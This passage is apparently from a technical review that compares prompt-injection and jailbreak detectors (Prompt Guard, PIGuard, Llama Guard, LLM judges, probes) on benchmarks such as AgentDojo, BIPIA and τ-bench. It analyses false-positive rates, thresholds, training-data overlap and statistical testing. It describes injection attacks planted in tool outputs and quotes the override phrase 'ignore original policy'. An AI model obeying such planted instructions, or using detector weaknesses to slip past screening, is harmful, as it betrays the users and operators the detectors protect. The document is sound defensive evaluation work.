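| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
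| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Fomin claims that the probe leads Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and the judge on indirect injections at a matched FPR. The probe clearly leads Llama Guard and the judge, but at 0.4% FPR Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly twice as many injections as the probe. Fomin did not run Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent because it cannot process tool descriptions, although Meta and Liu have both run it on tool outputs.

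The comparison between the probe and the released detectors is not quite even. The probe was not trained on the dataset it was tested on, while the released detectors may have been trained on some of the same data. Liu measured this overlap for one released detector. The probe also has an advantage, because its thresholds are oracle thresholds, set on the benign test inputs.

Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may come from a clue in the dataset. All these inputs have the same system prompt, which contains a secret password and tells the chatbot not to reveal it. Fomin passed the detector the whole conversation as text, so it could have been flagging the system prompt instead of the user's attack. Testing the detector on harmless questions under the same system prompt would show whether it was.

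A matched FPR also hides large differences between benign sources. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags 6.8% of inputs across the all-benign datasets, but 17.4% of Enron emails and 0.4% of prompts from Dolly. Enron supplies about a quarter of these inputs and 63% of the false alarms. Without it, the FPR would be 3.4%.

The threshold with the highest F1 varied just as widely: it was 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset and 0.73 on jayavibhav. BIPIA's low value is partly an artefact of its 95% attack rate, because flagging every input already gives an F1 of 0.98. On deepset, where attacks are a minority, flagging everything would give only 0.54, so the low threshold suggests that the probe gives unfamiliar attacks very low scores. An operator who kept the default threshold of 0.5 would lose 8 points of F1 on deepset and less than one on jayavibhav.

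### Judges with one operating point per prompt

The judge in the comparison is a general language model that Fomin instructed to classify each input as safe or unsafe. Its results depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. Fomin tried four wordings on 10,054 inputs from three datasets of indirect injections and three of benign text.

| Instruction to the judge | Recall, indirect injections | FPR |
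|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe at a threshold of 0.5, for comparison | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The judge returns one of two words rather than a score, so each instruction gives a single operating point and the operator has no threshold to adjust. The only other options are to flag nothing, flag everything, or choose at random between those and the judge's answer. If a study tests only one instruction, the recall it reports, whether 11% or 93%, is a result for that instruction and only weak evidence of what the underlying model can do.

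Rewriting the instruction is a poor substitute for moving a threshold. Naming the threat doubled recall and cut the FPR by almost two thirds, and no change of threshold could do both. The analyst instruction raised both recall and FPR, but very unevenly across sources. It flagged 40.6% of prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of benign BIPIA emails. The operator can learn a new instruction's recall and FPR only by testing it. Results for the basic instruction were also different on the full benchmark, with a recall of 7.1% at 4.4% FPR.

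Only the instruction with worked examples has nearly the same FPR as the probe, and its recall is 22 points lower than the probe's. The table does not show which is better at 18.9% FPR, because Fomin does not give the probe's recall at that rate.

Fomin's claim that such a judge cannot be smoothly thresholded holds only if we read just the word it returns. The language models in *Confidently Wrong* and in OpenAI's guardrail supply a score. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model, so Fomin could have read the probability it gave to "unsafe" and drawn a full ROC curve for each instruction.

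## Fifteen injection detectors on three benchmarks

Fomin left a dataset out of the detector's training, which a team that downloads a finished detector cannot do. The team has to rely on published benchmark scores, often without knowing whether the developers trained on the same benchmarks. Liu used fifteen released detectors and three benchmarks to test how well such scores predict what a detector does inside an agent. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026 with public code. Liu discloses that Claude wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under the author's direction.

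### Tool outputs with known labels

An agent's detector screens tool outputs, so the test needs some outputs that are certainly harmless and others that certainly contain an attack. AgentDojo can supply both, because Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave each of its 97 tasks a list of tool calls that solves it. Liu used these lists as follows:

1. Run the listed calls on the benchmark's simulated data, without an attack or a language model, and record every output. This gives 339 outputs, all harmless because nobody has planted anything in the data.
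2. Insert an attack wherever the benchmark lets a third party write, such as an email or a calendar entry, and run the same calls again.
3. Compare each output with the output of the same call in the clean run. Label it "injected" if the two differ and "benign" if they match.

The simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack's text doesn't work because AgentDojo rewraps long text when it formats its outputs. Liu's first attempt therefore labelled every output with one type of attack as benign, and any detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

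The main AgentDojo test uses three wordings of the attack and contains 432 injected and 585 benign outputs. The total is three times the original 339, so the benign outputs must be the same 195 counted three times. A 1% FPR allows five false alarms among 585, but the three copies of an output have the same score, so the threshold can flag only one of the 195. Liu's bootstrap treats the copies as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

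The 195 outputs are also easier than the full set of 339, because they exclude every output with text from a third party. With no attack present, PIGuard, which Li and Liu first called InjecGuard, flags 39 of the 195 (20%) at its default threshold and 61 of the other 144 (42%). Including those 144 outputs in the benign set could lower recall at a 1% FPR.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks produced 1,533 clean outputs, all of which Liu used as the benign set. The benchmark has no attacks of its own, so Liu appended instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 584 injected outputs. The test on the third benchmark, BIPIA, uses 1,200 benign emails, tables and coding answers, and 2,435 versions with an attack inserted.

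### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

The table gives recall for nine of the fifteen detectors. The thresholds are oracle thresholds, set on each benchmark's own benign inputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
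| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard is the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and the third worst on AgentDojo. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. A team that relied on that conclusion to protect an agent like AgentDojo's would have had almost no protection at a 1% FPR.

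At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but flags 20% of the benign outputs. Some benign outputs score as high as any attack, including a tool's confirmation that it has updated a password, which scores 1.00. Raising the threshold therefore removes most of the detected attacks before it removes false alarms like this one.

The benchmarks also differ in what the attacker wants. All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also has attacks that change how the model answers the user's question and attacks that give it an unrelated task. Apart from PIGuard, Prompt Guard 1 did best on BIPIA's unrelated-task attacks, catching 39%, and the other detectors caught at most 20%.

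Liu also had two general language models judge each output after seeing the user's request. At a 1% FPR, the judge based on Qwen2.5 7B caught 57.4% of attacks on AgentDojo, 54.3% on τ-bench and 14.9% on BIPIA. Within BIPIA, it caught more than 60% of attacks on code but only 1% of those that alter an answer. Liu asked it about actions and tasks the user had not requested, and tried only one version of these instructions, so it might have caught more of the altered answers if asked a different question.

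### How well the rankings carry over

Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For each pair of detectors, the evaluator checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If C pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and D pairs are reversed, the correlation for n detectors is

(C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. In the table, the pair counts and the correlation in the last row are calculated from Liu's published results.

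| Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 |
| Recall, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 |
| Recall, BIPIA and τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 |
| FPR, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 83 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Recall, two sets of attack wordings on AgentDojo | 97 | 8 | 0.85 |

The other seven pairs in the FPR row are ties, and the correlation of 0.67 includes an adjustment for them.

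A detector's recall ranking on BIPIA does not predict its ranking on AgentDojo. The correlations of 0.28 and 0.31 are less conclusive, because with fifteen detectors a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They are compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one.

The correlation also gives every pair of detectors equal weight, including detectors nobody would choose, while an operator cares most about the top of the ranking. Horizon-Labs is first on both agent benchmarks, so an operator who picked the best detector on AgentDojo would also have had the best one on τ-bench. An operator who picked Prismor, which is ten points behind on AgentDojo, would have missed 85% of the attacks on τ-bench.

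AgentDojo and τ-bench differ in their tools, output format, attacks and attack locations, so the low correlation between them cannot show which difference matters. The last row of the table compares the three attack wordings used in the main test with five others, keeping everything else the same, and the ranking changes little. But AgentDojo's wordings all give the model an explicit instruction. In *WAInjectBench*, a 2025 benchmark for agents that browse the web, some detectors recognise explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely fail on attacks without them. A larger change in the attacks could therefore alter the ranking much more.

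Liu concludes that false-positive behaviour on tool outputs is a stable property of a detector, while recall is not. The correlations behind this claim are not quite comparable, because Liu measures FPR at the default threshold of 0.5 but recall at thresholds set for a 1% FPR. A detector that gives high scores to everything will have a high FPR at 0.5 on both benchmarks, however well it ranks attacks above benign outputs. Recall at the default threshold might be equally stable, but Liu reports it for only four methods.

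The FPR can also change when the detector and threshold stay the same. Sheltron takes a label for the source of each input. When Liu changed this label from "other" to "tool result", Sheltron's FPR fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. Its recall at a 1% FPR on AgentDojo also fell, from 30.3% to 20.1%, so the more specific label lowered the scores without better separating attacks from benign outputs at that rate.

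An operator who plans to keep the default threshold can still use the FPR ranking, provided it was measured on tool outputs. Qualifire's Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation but less than 1% of the tool outputs on either benchmark. PIGuard flagged 9.4% of the ordinary text and 29.5% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard leads on BIPIA because it was trained on data from that benchmark. Li and Liu list BIPIA among their training sources, with 558 benign inputs and 558 that contain attacks, and they also use it as a test set. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and documents, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

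BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. All the BIPIA results above use only the test half. PIGuard's recall at a 1% FPR was 95.1% on the test half alone and 97.9% when Liu used both halves, so memorised attack strings account for little of its performance.

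The search also found 31% of BIPIA's benign emails and 22% of its benign coding answers in PIGuard's training data, and Liu does not report removing them from the test. PIGuard may therefore have given some benign test inputs low scores because it had seen them labelled as benign in training. This would allow a lower threshold at the same FPR, which would raise recall on attacks it had never seen.

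PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench. In the training data, each attack appeared in a short prompt with a general task, whereas in τ-bench it was part of a product name inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with one it had not, so having seen an attack's text did not visibly help it when the surrounding text was new.

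This comparison is good evidence against a large benefit from familiarity, because the format and the detector are the same for both groups, but it is weaker evidence against a small benefit. Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, and they account for about 85 outputs if they appeared as often as the others. Even if those outputs are treated as independent, the comparison cannot rule out that familiarity raised recall by up to about eight percentage points.

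Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five training sources that contain injections in documents or tool responses and found no BIPIA or InjecAgent attacks and no AgentDojo attack templates. Even so, Horizon-Labs is the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes from this and the PIGuard results that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs.

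Other detectors fit this explanation less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it catches only 20.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 and Prismor had no such training, according to their documentation, yet both versions of Prompt Guard 2 catch more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark. Liu suggests that Prismor does well on AgentDojo because the attacks there resemble the direct injections it was trained on. That is plausible, but "form" then means the format of the tool output for Horizon-Labs and the wording of the attack for Prismor. A proper test of the explanation would train two copies of one model on the same attacks, presented to one copy as short prompts and to the other inside tool outputs.

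Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough to allow such a search, and the search detects only exact copies. Wolf Defender's developers report testing it on attacks taken from AgentDojo but keep its training data private. Wolf Defender's 73.8% on AgentDojo may therefore be less independent than the figure for Horizon-Labs.

### From outputs to tasks

PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, but the share of tasks it blocks better reflects what users experience. Liu counts a task as blocked if any of its outputs is flagged, and by that count PIGuard blocks 59.8% of tasks (95% interval 51% to 70%).

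The two rates have a simple relationship if the errors are independent. A detector with an FPR of p lets one benign output through with probability 1 − p. It lets all N outputs of a task through with probability (1 − p)^N, so it blocks the task with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 per task. The table compares the formula's prediction for a task with that many outputs with the share of tasks each detector blocked.

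| Detector | FPR per output | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 21% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3% | 3.1% |

The prediction is too high when the FPR is high, partly because tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had one output and the other half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but PIGuard would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall. False alarms also cluster in tasks that call similar tools several times, and a second false alarm in the same task doesn't increase the number of tasks blocked.

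How false positives cluster within tasks can change which detector looks better. Prompt Guard 1 flags 108 outputs across 52 tasks, and PIGuard flags 100 across 58. An operator would therefore prefer PIGuard when comparing FPR per output, but Prompt Guard 1 when counting blocked tasks.

In use, the share of blocked tasks could be higher than in the replay, because a real agent may make more calls than the benchmark's solution needs. But a flag does not always cause a task to fail. If the software only drops the flagged output, the agent may manage without it, and some tasks would have failed anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues ran a live agent that stopped whenever ProtectAI's detector flagged an output, and found that false positives significantly reduced the share of tasks it completed.

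An operator can also start from the share of tasks it is willing to block and work backwards. To block at most a share α of tasks with N outputs each, the FPR per output must be no higher than

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To wrongly block at most 5% of tasks, a detector needs a false positive rate of at most 1.5% per output if there are 3.5 outputs per task. AgentDojo's longest tasks need up to 18 calls, which lowers the limit to 0.28%. At the 1% false positive rate used for Liu's recall figures, a detector would block about 17% of such tasks.

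Counting by task can also raise recall. If the same attack appears in several outputs, the detector has several chances to catch it, but it must do so before the agent follows the attack's instructions. These chances are far from independent, because each output contains the same attack text.

### From windows to documents

The same formula applies to the windows of a long document. DeFuse, the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, uses 15-word windows that start every five words. If a document has 402 windows and each has an FPR of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%.

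*Defusing Explosive Prompts* measured the effect at seven document lengths, using 500 benign documents and 500 with attacks at each length. All the documents were cut from one collection of emails, and the threshold was always 0.5. The last column shows what the formula predicts for an FPR of 2% per window, a value chosen here to fit the measurements.

| Words | Windows in a benign document | AUROC | F1 | FPR, measured | FPR, predicted |
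|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 6.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 30.6% | 30% |
| 500 | 98 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 85.6% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.999 | 0.670 | 98.4% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.998 | 0.667 | 100% | 100% |

The formula fits well for texts longer than 20 words, even though neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so cannot be fully independent. A single FPR per window accounts for almost all of the rise from 31% to 100%.

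F1 falls from 0.969 to 0.667 while AUROC barely changes. DeFuse catches nearly every attack at this threshold, and each test has equal numbers of attacks and benign documents. With recall at 1, the formula for F1 reduces to

F1 = 2 / (2 + FPR),

which reproduces every F1 in the table. The lowest value, 0.667, is what a detector would get by flagging everything. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* therefore concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold is, not how well the detector separates the classes. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would think that DeFuse stops working on long documents, when an operator could restore most of its performance by raising the threshold.

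A threshold set on short documents fails on long ones for the same reason. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* chose a threshold for a 5% FPR on Enron emails and applied it unchanged to four other collections.

| Benign documents | Median words | Windows at that length | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (held out) | 200 | 38 | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 200 | 38 | 9.3% |
| Web pages (C4) | 212 | 40 | 17.7% |
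| Wikipedia articles | 979 | 193 | 46.0% |
| US government reports | 6,690 | 1,335 | 83.9% |

On the government reports, DeFuse flags 84% of harmless documents despite an AUROC of 0.994. The paper attributes this failure to the number of windows rather than the subject matter. When the researchers cut all documents to 100 words and set a new threshold on Enron emails of that length, the FPR was between 3.6% and 8.5% on all five collections.

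Length is clearly the main cause for the reports, but it may not be the only one. The median web page is barely longer than the median Enron email, yet the FPR on web pages is three times as high. A minority of very long pages could explain this, since they would barely affect the median. A difference in content could also explain it, since even at 100 words DeFuse flagged 6.3% of the web pages and 3.6% of the Enron emails.

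The paper recommends setting thresholds by document length, with the same inverse formula it uses for tasks. Holding the FPR at 5% for a document with 1,335 windows requires an FPR per window of about 0.004%, or one in 26,000. By the 3/n rule, an operator would need about 78,000 independent benign windows without a false alarm to support a rate that low.

Other detectors have to handle long inputs too. Prompt Guard's documentation says to split them into 512-token segments, and Liu took the highest segment score, so Prompt Guard's FPR can also grow with length. PIGuard reads only the first 512 tokens, so it has one chance per output to raise a false alarm, but it cannot detect an attack after that point.

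An operator can avoid assuming independence by calibrating on complete documents or tasks, each scored by its highest-scoring window or output, but this leaves fewer examples to calibrate on. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 benign outputs, which would put its FPR per output below about 0.9% if the outputs were independent. Those outputs come from only 97 tasks, so the share of tasks it blocks could still be as high as 3%.

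## Comparing published results when the test data differ

Published test results for the same detector often differ so much that they seem to describe different products. One example is ProtectAI v2, a DeBERTa classifier with 184 million parameters that anyone can download and several research groups have run. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new detector that screens retrieved documents. Rai and Liu name the same model file, so a difference in version does not explain why their results disagree.

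| Study | Threshold | Benign inputs | Attacks | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Default | Emails, ordinary instructions | Password extraction | 100% | 4.2% |
| Fomin | Default | The same | Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| Fomin | Default | The same | Indirect injections | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Fomin | Default | The same | Harmful requests | 0% | 4.2% |
| Rai | Apparently default | Synthetic documents | Instructions in synthetic documents | 88.8% | 7.0% |
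| Liu | Default | Software documentation, emails, web pages | None | – | 3.8% |
| Liu | Default | AgentDojo tool outputs | None | – | 30.1% |
| Liu | Default | τ-bench tool outputs | None | – | 66.9% |
| Liu | Set for 1% FPR | AgentDojo tool outputs | AgentDojo | 0.5% | 1% |
| Liu | Set for 1% FPR | τ-bench tool outputs | InjecAgent | 10.1% | 1% |
| Liu | Set for 1% FPR | BIPIA emails, tables, code | BIPIA | 0.7% | 1% |
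| Jacob and colleagues | Set for 1% FPR | Chat, application queries | Injections in application queries | 2.0% | 1% |

Shire and Kim also ran ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold. They compare results only within groups of detectors, because they tuned the thresholds of their own detectors but not those of the released ones.

In Fomin's four rows, the threshold and the benign inputs stay the same, but recall ranges from 0% to 100%, so changing the attacks alone can change recall that much. The 100% is somewhat suspect because Prompt Guard 2 also had a perfect score on the password attacks, which all share one system prompt.

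Liu's three rows at the default threshold differ only in their benign inputs, yet the FPR ranges from 3.8% to 66.9%. The 3.8% is itself an average of different rates: 0.5% on web pages, 1.2% on emails and 9.8% on READMEs, the documentation files of software projects. Stripping the markup from the READMEs cut their rate to 4.2%, so formatting accounts for part of the difference. Fomin's average of 4.2% is close to Liu's 3.8% but doesn't confirm it, because the two averages cover different sources and could easily have differed more.

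The threshold probably explains much of the gap between Rai's recall of 88.8% and Liu's 0.5%. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, so Liu had to raise the threshold to get that rate down to 1%. The same change removed almost all of PIGuard's recall. But the two studies also used different attacks and different benign text, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap each of the three differences explains. The 8.0% and the 0.7% are easier to reconcile, because more than half of Fomin's indirect injections come from BIPIA and a stricter threshold would catch fewer of them.

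Results also depend on how the test data are labelled. Pooling Fomin's plainly harmful requests, which injection detectors are not designed to catch, with the jailbreaks would lower the recall of ProtectAI v2 from 73.6% to about 56%. Rai's labels probably raise the detector's scores. One language model wrote the records, a second labelled them without seeing the original labels, and Rai kept only the records on which the two agreed. This removed 81 of the 740 test records, and the disagreements were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Rai separately tested 120 pairs of documents containing the same sentence, which is harmless in one document and an attack in the other. ProtectAI v2 classified both documents correctly in 54.2% of the pairs.

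### An average that follows the mix

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows how much a single FPR can depend on the make-up of the benign set. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools. The defence combines hand-written rules with a measure of similarity to known examples. The researchers reviewed their own defence's decisions on 5,000 records one at a time.

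The defence's reported FPR was 11.7% across 1,521 benign records, of which 774 were original texts and 747 were texts placed inside a fixed wrapper that imitates a tool call. The defence flagged 19.9% of the originals and 3.2% of the wrapped records. The wrapper made hardly any difference to a separate rule engine tested on its own. The 80% and 20% rows below are calculated from the two groups' rates.

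| Originals as a share of benign records | FPR, layered defence | FPR, rule engine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| 51% (as tested) | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

The layered defence has the lower FPR when originals make up less than about 16% of the benign set, and the higher FPR above that share. A team could reverse the order by wrapping more of its benign texts. The layered defence also has higher recall, 94.8% against 61.1%, so it looks better on both measures on wrapped text, but on original text the operator has to weigh that higher recall against a higher FPR.

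Because most wrapped records have their source text in the same corpus, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare each text with its own wrapped copy. Wrapping removed 139 false alarms and created five. It also raised recall on attacks from 86.0% to 98.0%, because the wrappers for attacks contain phrases such as "ignore original policy" and the wrapper for benign texts does not. A rule that uses only the wrapper catches 72.8% of all attacks without a false alarm, more than the rule engine catches with 93 patterns. Two thirds of the corpus therefore contains another instance of the dataset shortcut. On texts with no wrapper and no duplicate, the defence had a recall of 85.8% and an FPR of 21.1%.

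The definition of a "flag" made an even larger difference. The defence can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person, and the 11.7% figure includes referrals as flags. Counting only blocked inputs gives an FPR of 1.5% and a recall of 0.8% for the same run on the same records. Neither pair of figures shows that the defence referred 68.5% of all inputs to a person.

### Matching a rival's published rate

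If two detectors were tested at different thresholds, they can be compared by adjusting one detector's threshold until its FPR equals the rate published for the other, provided both rates come from the same benign inputs. With different benign inputs, the same detector can need different thresholds to reach the same FPR, and its detection rate can then differ even on identical attacks.

In the earlier example of ten attacks and twenty benign inputs, the detector catches 80% of the attacks at a 10% FPR. Suppose a second team tests the same detector on the same attacks but collects easier benign text, on which every score is half as high. That team can lower the threshold to just above 0.275 without exceeding two false alarms, and the detector then catches 90% of the attacks. Both teams report an FPR of 10%, but the second team's threshold is much lower and would flag five of the first team's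 twenty benign inputs, or 25%. Equal FPRs therefore indicate equally strict thresholds only when they are measured on the same benign inputs.

Goehausen and Sousa use this kind of matching throughout their report on Gate, their company's detector. Instead of rerunning the rival products, they looked up a rival's published FPR for each benchmark and set Gate's threshold to produce the same rate on the dataset of the same name. This is much better than ignoring the operating point, and they acknowledge the remaining differences in evaluation splits, dataset versions and preprocessing.

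Papers that name the same dataset may test on different prompts from it. The deepset collection has 546 training prompts and 116 test prompts. Fomin reports results for the two sets separately, while Goehausen and Sousa use all 662 prompts. Goehausen and Sousa match their detector to Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, at an FPR of 0.7% on this collection. That is about three false alarms at most, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

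Goehausen and Sousa compare results with Lakera Guard on seven benchmarks, but only two of the comparisons are made at a published false-positive rate (FPR). One of those two is at an FPR of 29.5%, which is far too high for an operator to use. For three others, the published source gives no FPR, so Goehausen and Sousa use 1% instead. The remaining two benchmarks contain only benign prompts, so there is no recall to compare once the FPRs are equal.

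On that benchmark, Gate's F1 is 0.845 and Lakera Guard's published F1 is 0.809. To allow for Lakera Guard's smaller sample, Goehausen and Sousa drew subsamples of 380 from their own 400 inputs and report an interval of 0.837 to 0.854. An interval this narrow suggests that they drew without replacement, so each subsample contained 95% of the 400 inputs. An interval that reflected ordinary sampling error would be about four and a half times as wide, with 0.809 near its lower edge. Sampling error in Lakera Guard's score would make the comparison even less certain.

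The choice of which comparisons to print also favours Gate against other rivals. Goehausen and Sousa omit the matched result whenever moving the threshold would lower Gate's score. They go down the list of rivals until they find one that has a published FPR and for which moving the threshold raises Gate's score. On deepset, the best rival has an F1 of 88.0%, but the matched line compares Gate with one that has 61.5%.

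Their matched thresholds are also oracle thresholds, which they acknowledge makes the results slightly too favourable. The effect can be large on a small set. On their BIPIA sample of 125 inputs, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at the threshold used for all benchmarks, below the best rival's 88.0%. It rises to 91.9% with a threshold picked on those same inputs to give no false alarms.

### Spectrum bias in diagnostic medicine

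Physicians met these problems long before injection detectors existed. They call recall "sensitivity", and their "specificity" is one minus the FPR. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests looked excellent when introduced but disappointed later. They attributed this partly to early studies, which often compared plainly ill people with plainly healthy ones. In practice, doctors also see patients with early or mild disease, whom a test is more likely to miss, and patients with other conditions that produce similar signs, whom it is more likely to flag. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion spectrum bias.

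Hard benign prompts are like patients who have a similar condition but not the disease, and disguised attacks are like mild cases of the disease. Like recall and FPR, sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients with and without the disease are tested, though textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test because they don't depend on how common the disease is. Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that whoever establishes the true diagnosis should do so independently of the test, and the same caution applies when a detector's output helps decide which inputs count as attacks.

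Medical researchers have also worked out how to combine studies that used different thresholds. Averaging recall and FPR separately gives misleading results. For example, if one study of the ten-attack detector reports 40% recall at a 0% FPR and another reports 90% at 20%, the averages are 65% recall and a 10% FPR, but the detector catches 80% of attacks at a 10% FPR. The averages understate its recall because the ROC curve lies above the straight line between the two points.

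A joint meta-analysis models the two rates together. It converts each rate x to its log-odds, logit x = log(x / (1 − x)), and assumes that study i draws its pair from a two-dimensional normal distribution:

(logit TPRᵢ, logit FPRᵢ) ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here μ contains the two averages, and Σ describes how much each rate varies between studies and how strongly the two vary together. The model treats the counts within each study as binomial, so small studies carry less weight. Recall and FPR rise together if the studies differ mainly in threshold, and the analyst can then draw a summary ROC curve through the studies' results.

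Keeping the two rates together also makes sense for detectors, but the model is mostly unsuitable for them. It has five parameters to estimate, and only Fomin and Rai in the table give both rates for ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold. The large changes in that detector's FPR occurred at a constant threshold, so a curve through such points would not show how the rates change when an operator moves the threshold. The model also assumes that studies are independent draws from a population of similar studies, but detector studies repeatedly use the same few datasets.

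Evaluating a detector also differs from evaluating a medical test. A hospital can enrol every patient who arrives with a given complaint and so sample the people the test is for. An operator can sample benign traffic in the same way, but not future attacks. Attackers can also adapt to a new detector, whereas a disease's symptoms do not change in response to a new test. But rerunning a detector on somebody else's inputs takes little effort, while retesting patients is expensive and often impossible. It is therefore usually better to rerun the detectors than to model the disagreement between their published results.

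### Running the comparison

A sound comparison of two or more detectors takes six steps:

1. Collect one set of inputs for all the detectors, from the kind of traffic the operator expects. Write down what counts as an attack and what counts as a flag, and give each detector its input in the form its documentation asks for.
2. Search each detector's published training data for the test inputs, benign ones included, and remove what you find. Newly written inputs are safer, since few developers publish enough to search.
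3. Set every threshold on separate calibration inputs from the same sources, aiming at the same FPR or the same recall, and then leave it alone.
4. Run the detectors, save the score and the decision for every input, and compute the FPR or recall that each one actually reached.
5. Test the differences in pairs, separately for attacks and for benign inputs.
6. Report each dataset before any average, and state the weights behind the average.

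Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show why the fourth step matters. They found four different values for one threshold in their own released code. They also found that the rule for blocking high-scoring inputs had blocked nothing after the first 48 inputs, because the component that supplied the thresholds changed them after a warm-up period. The defence blocked twelve attacks early in the run, but when exact copies appeared later, it only referred them to a person. The researchers could see this because they had kept the individual decisions. Rerunning the inputs in a different order would be another way to detect it.

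For the fifth step, the usual test is McNemar's. It ignores the inputs on which two detectors agree and counts the rest. If detector A alone flags b inputs and detector B alone flags c, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the wrapper comparison the two counts are 139 and 5, so χ² = 133²/144, or 122.8.

Pairing matters because the same two recalls can give different test results. Suppose A catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and B catches 880. If A alone catches 30 and B alone catches 10, χ² is 9.0, which is good evidence that A is better on such attacks. If A alone catches 120 and B alone catches 100, χ² is 1.6, and the difference could easily be chance. The published recalls would be 90% and 88% in both cases. Comparing many detectors will also produce some significant differences by chance. If Liu's fifteen detectors were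 all equally good, about five of the 105 pairs would still look significant at the 5% level.

McNemar's test assumes that the inputs are independent, but copies and rewordings of the same text are not independent. The 747 benign texts in the wrapper comparison come from only 549 distinct sources, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş repeated the comparison by source. Wrapping lowered the share of flagged texts for 102 sources and raised it for four. For their headline FPR, they resampled whole groups of related records, which widened the 95% interval from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%.

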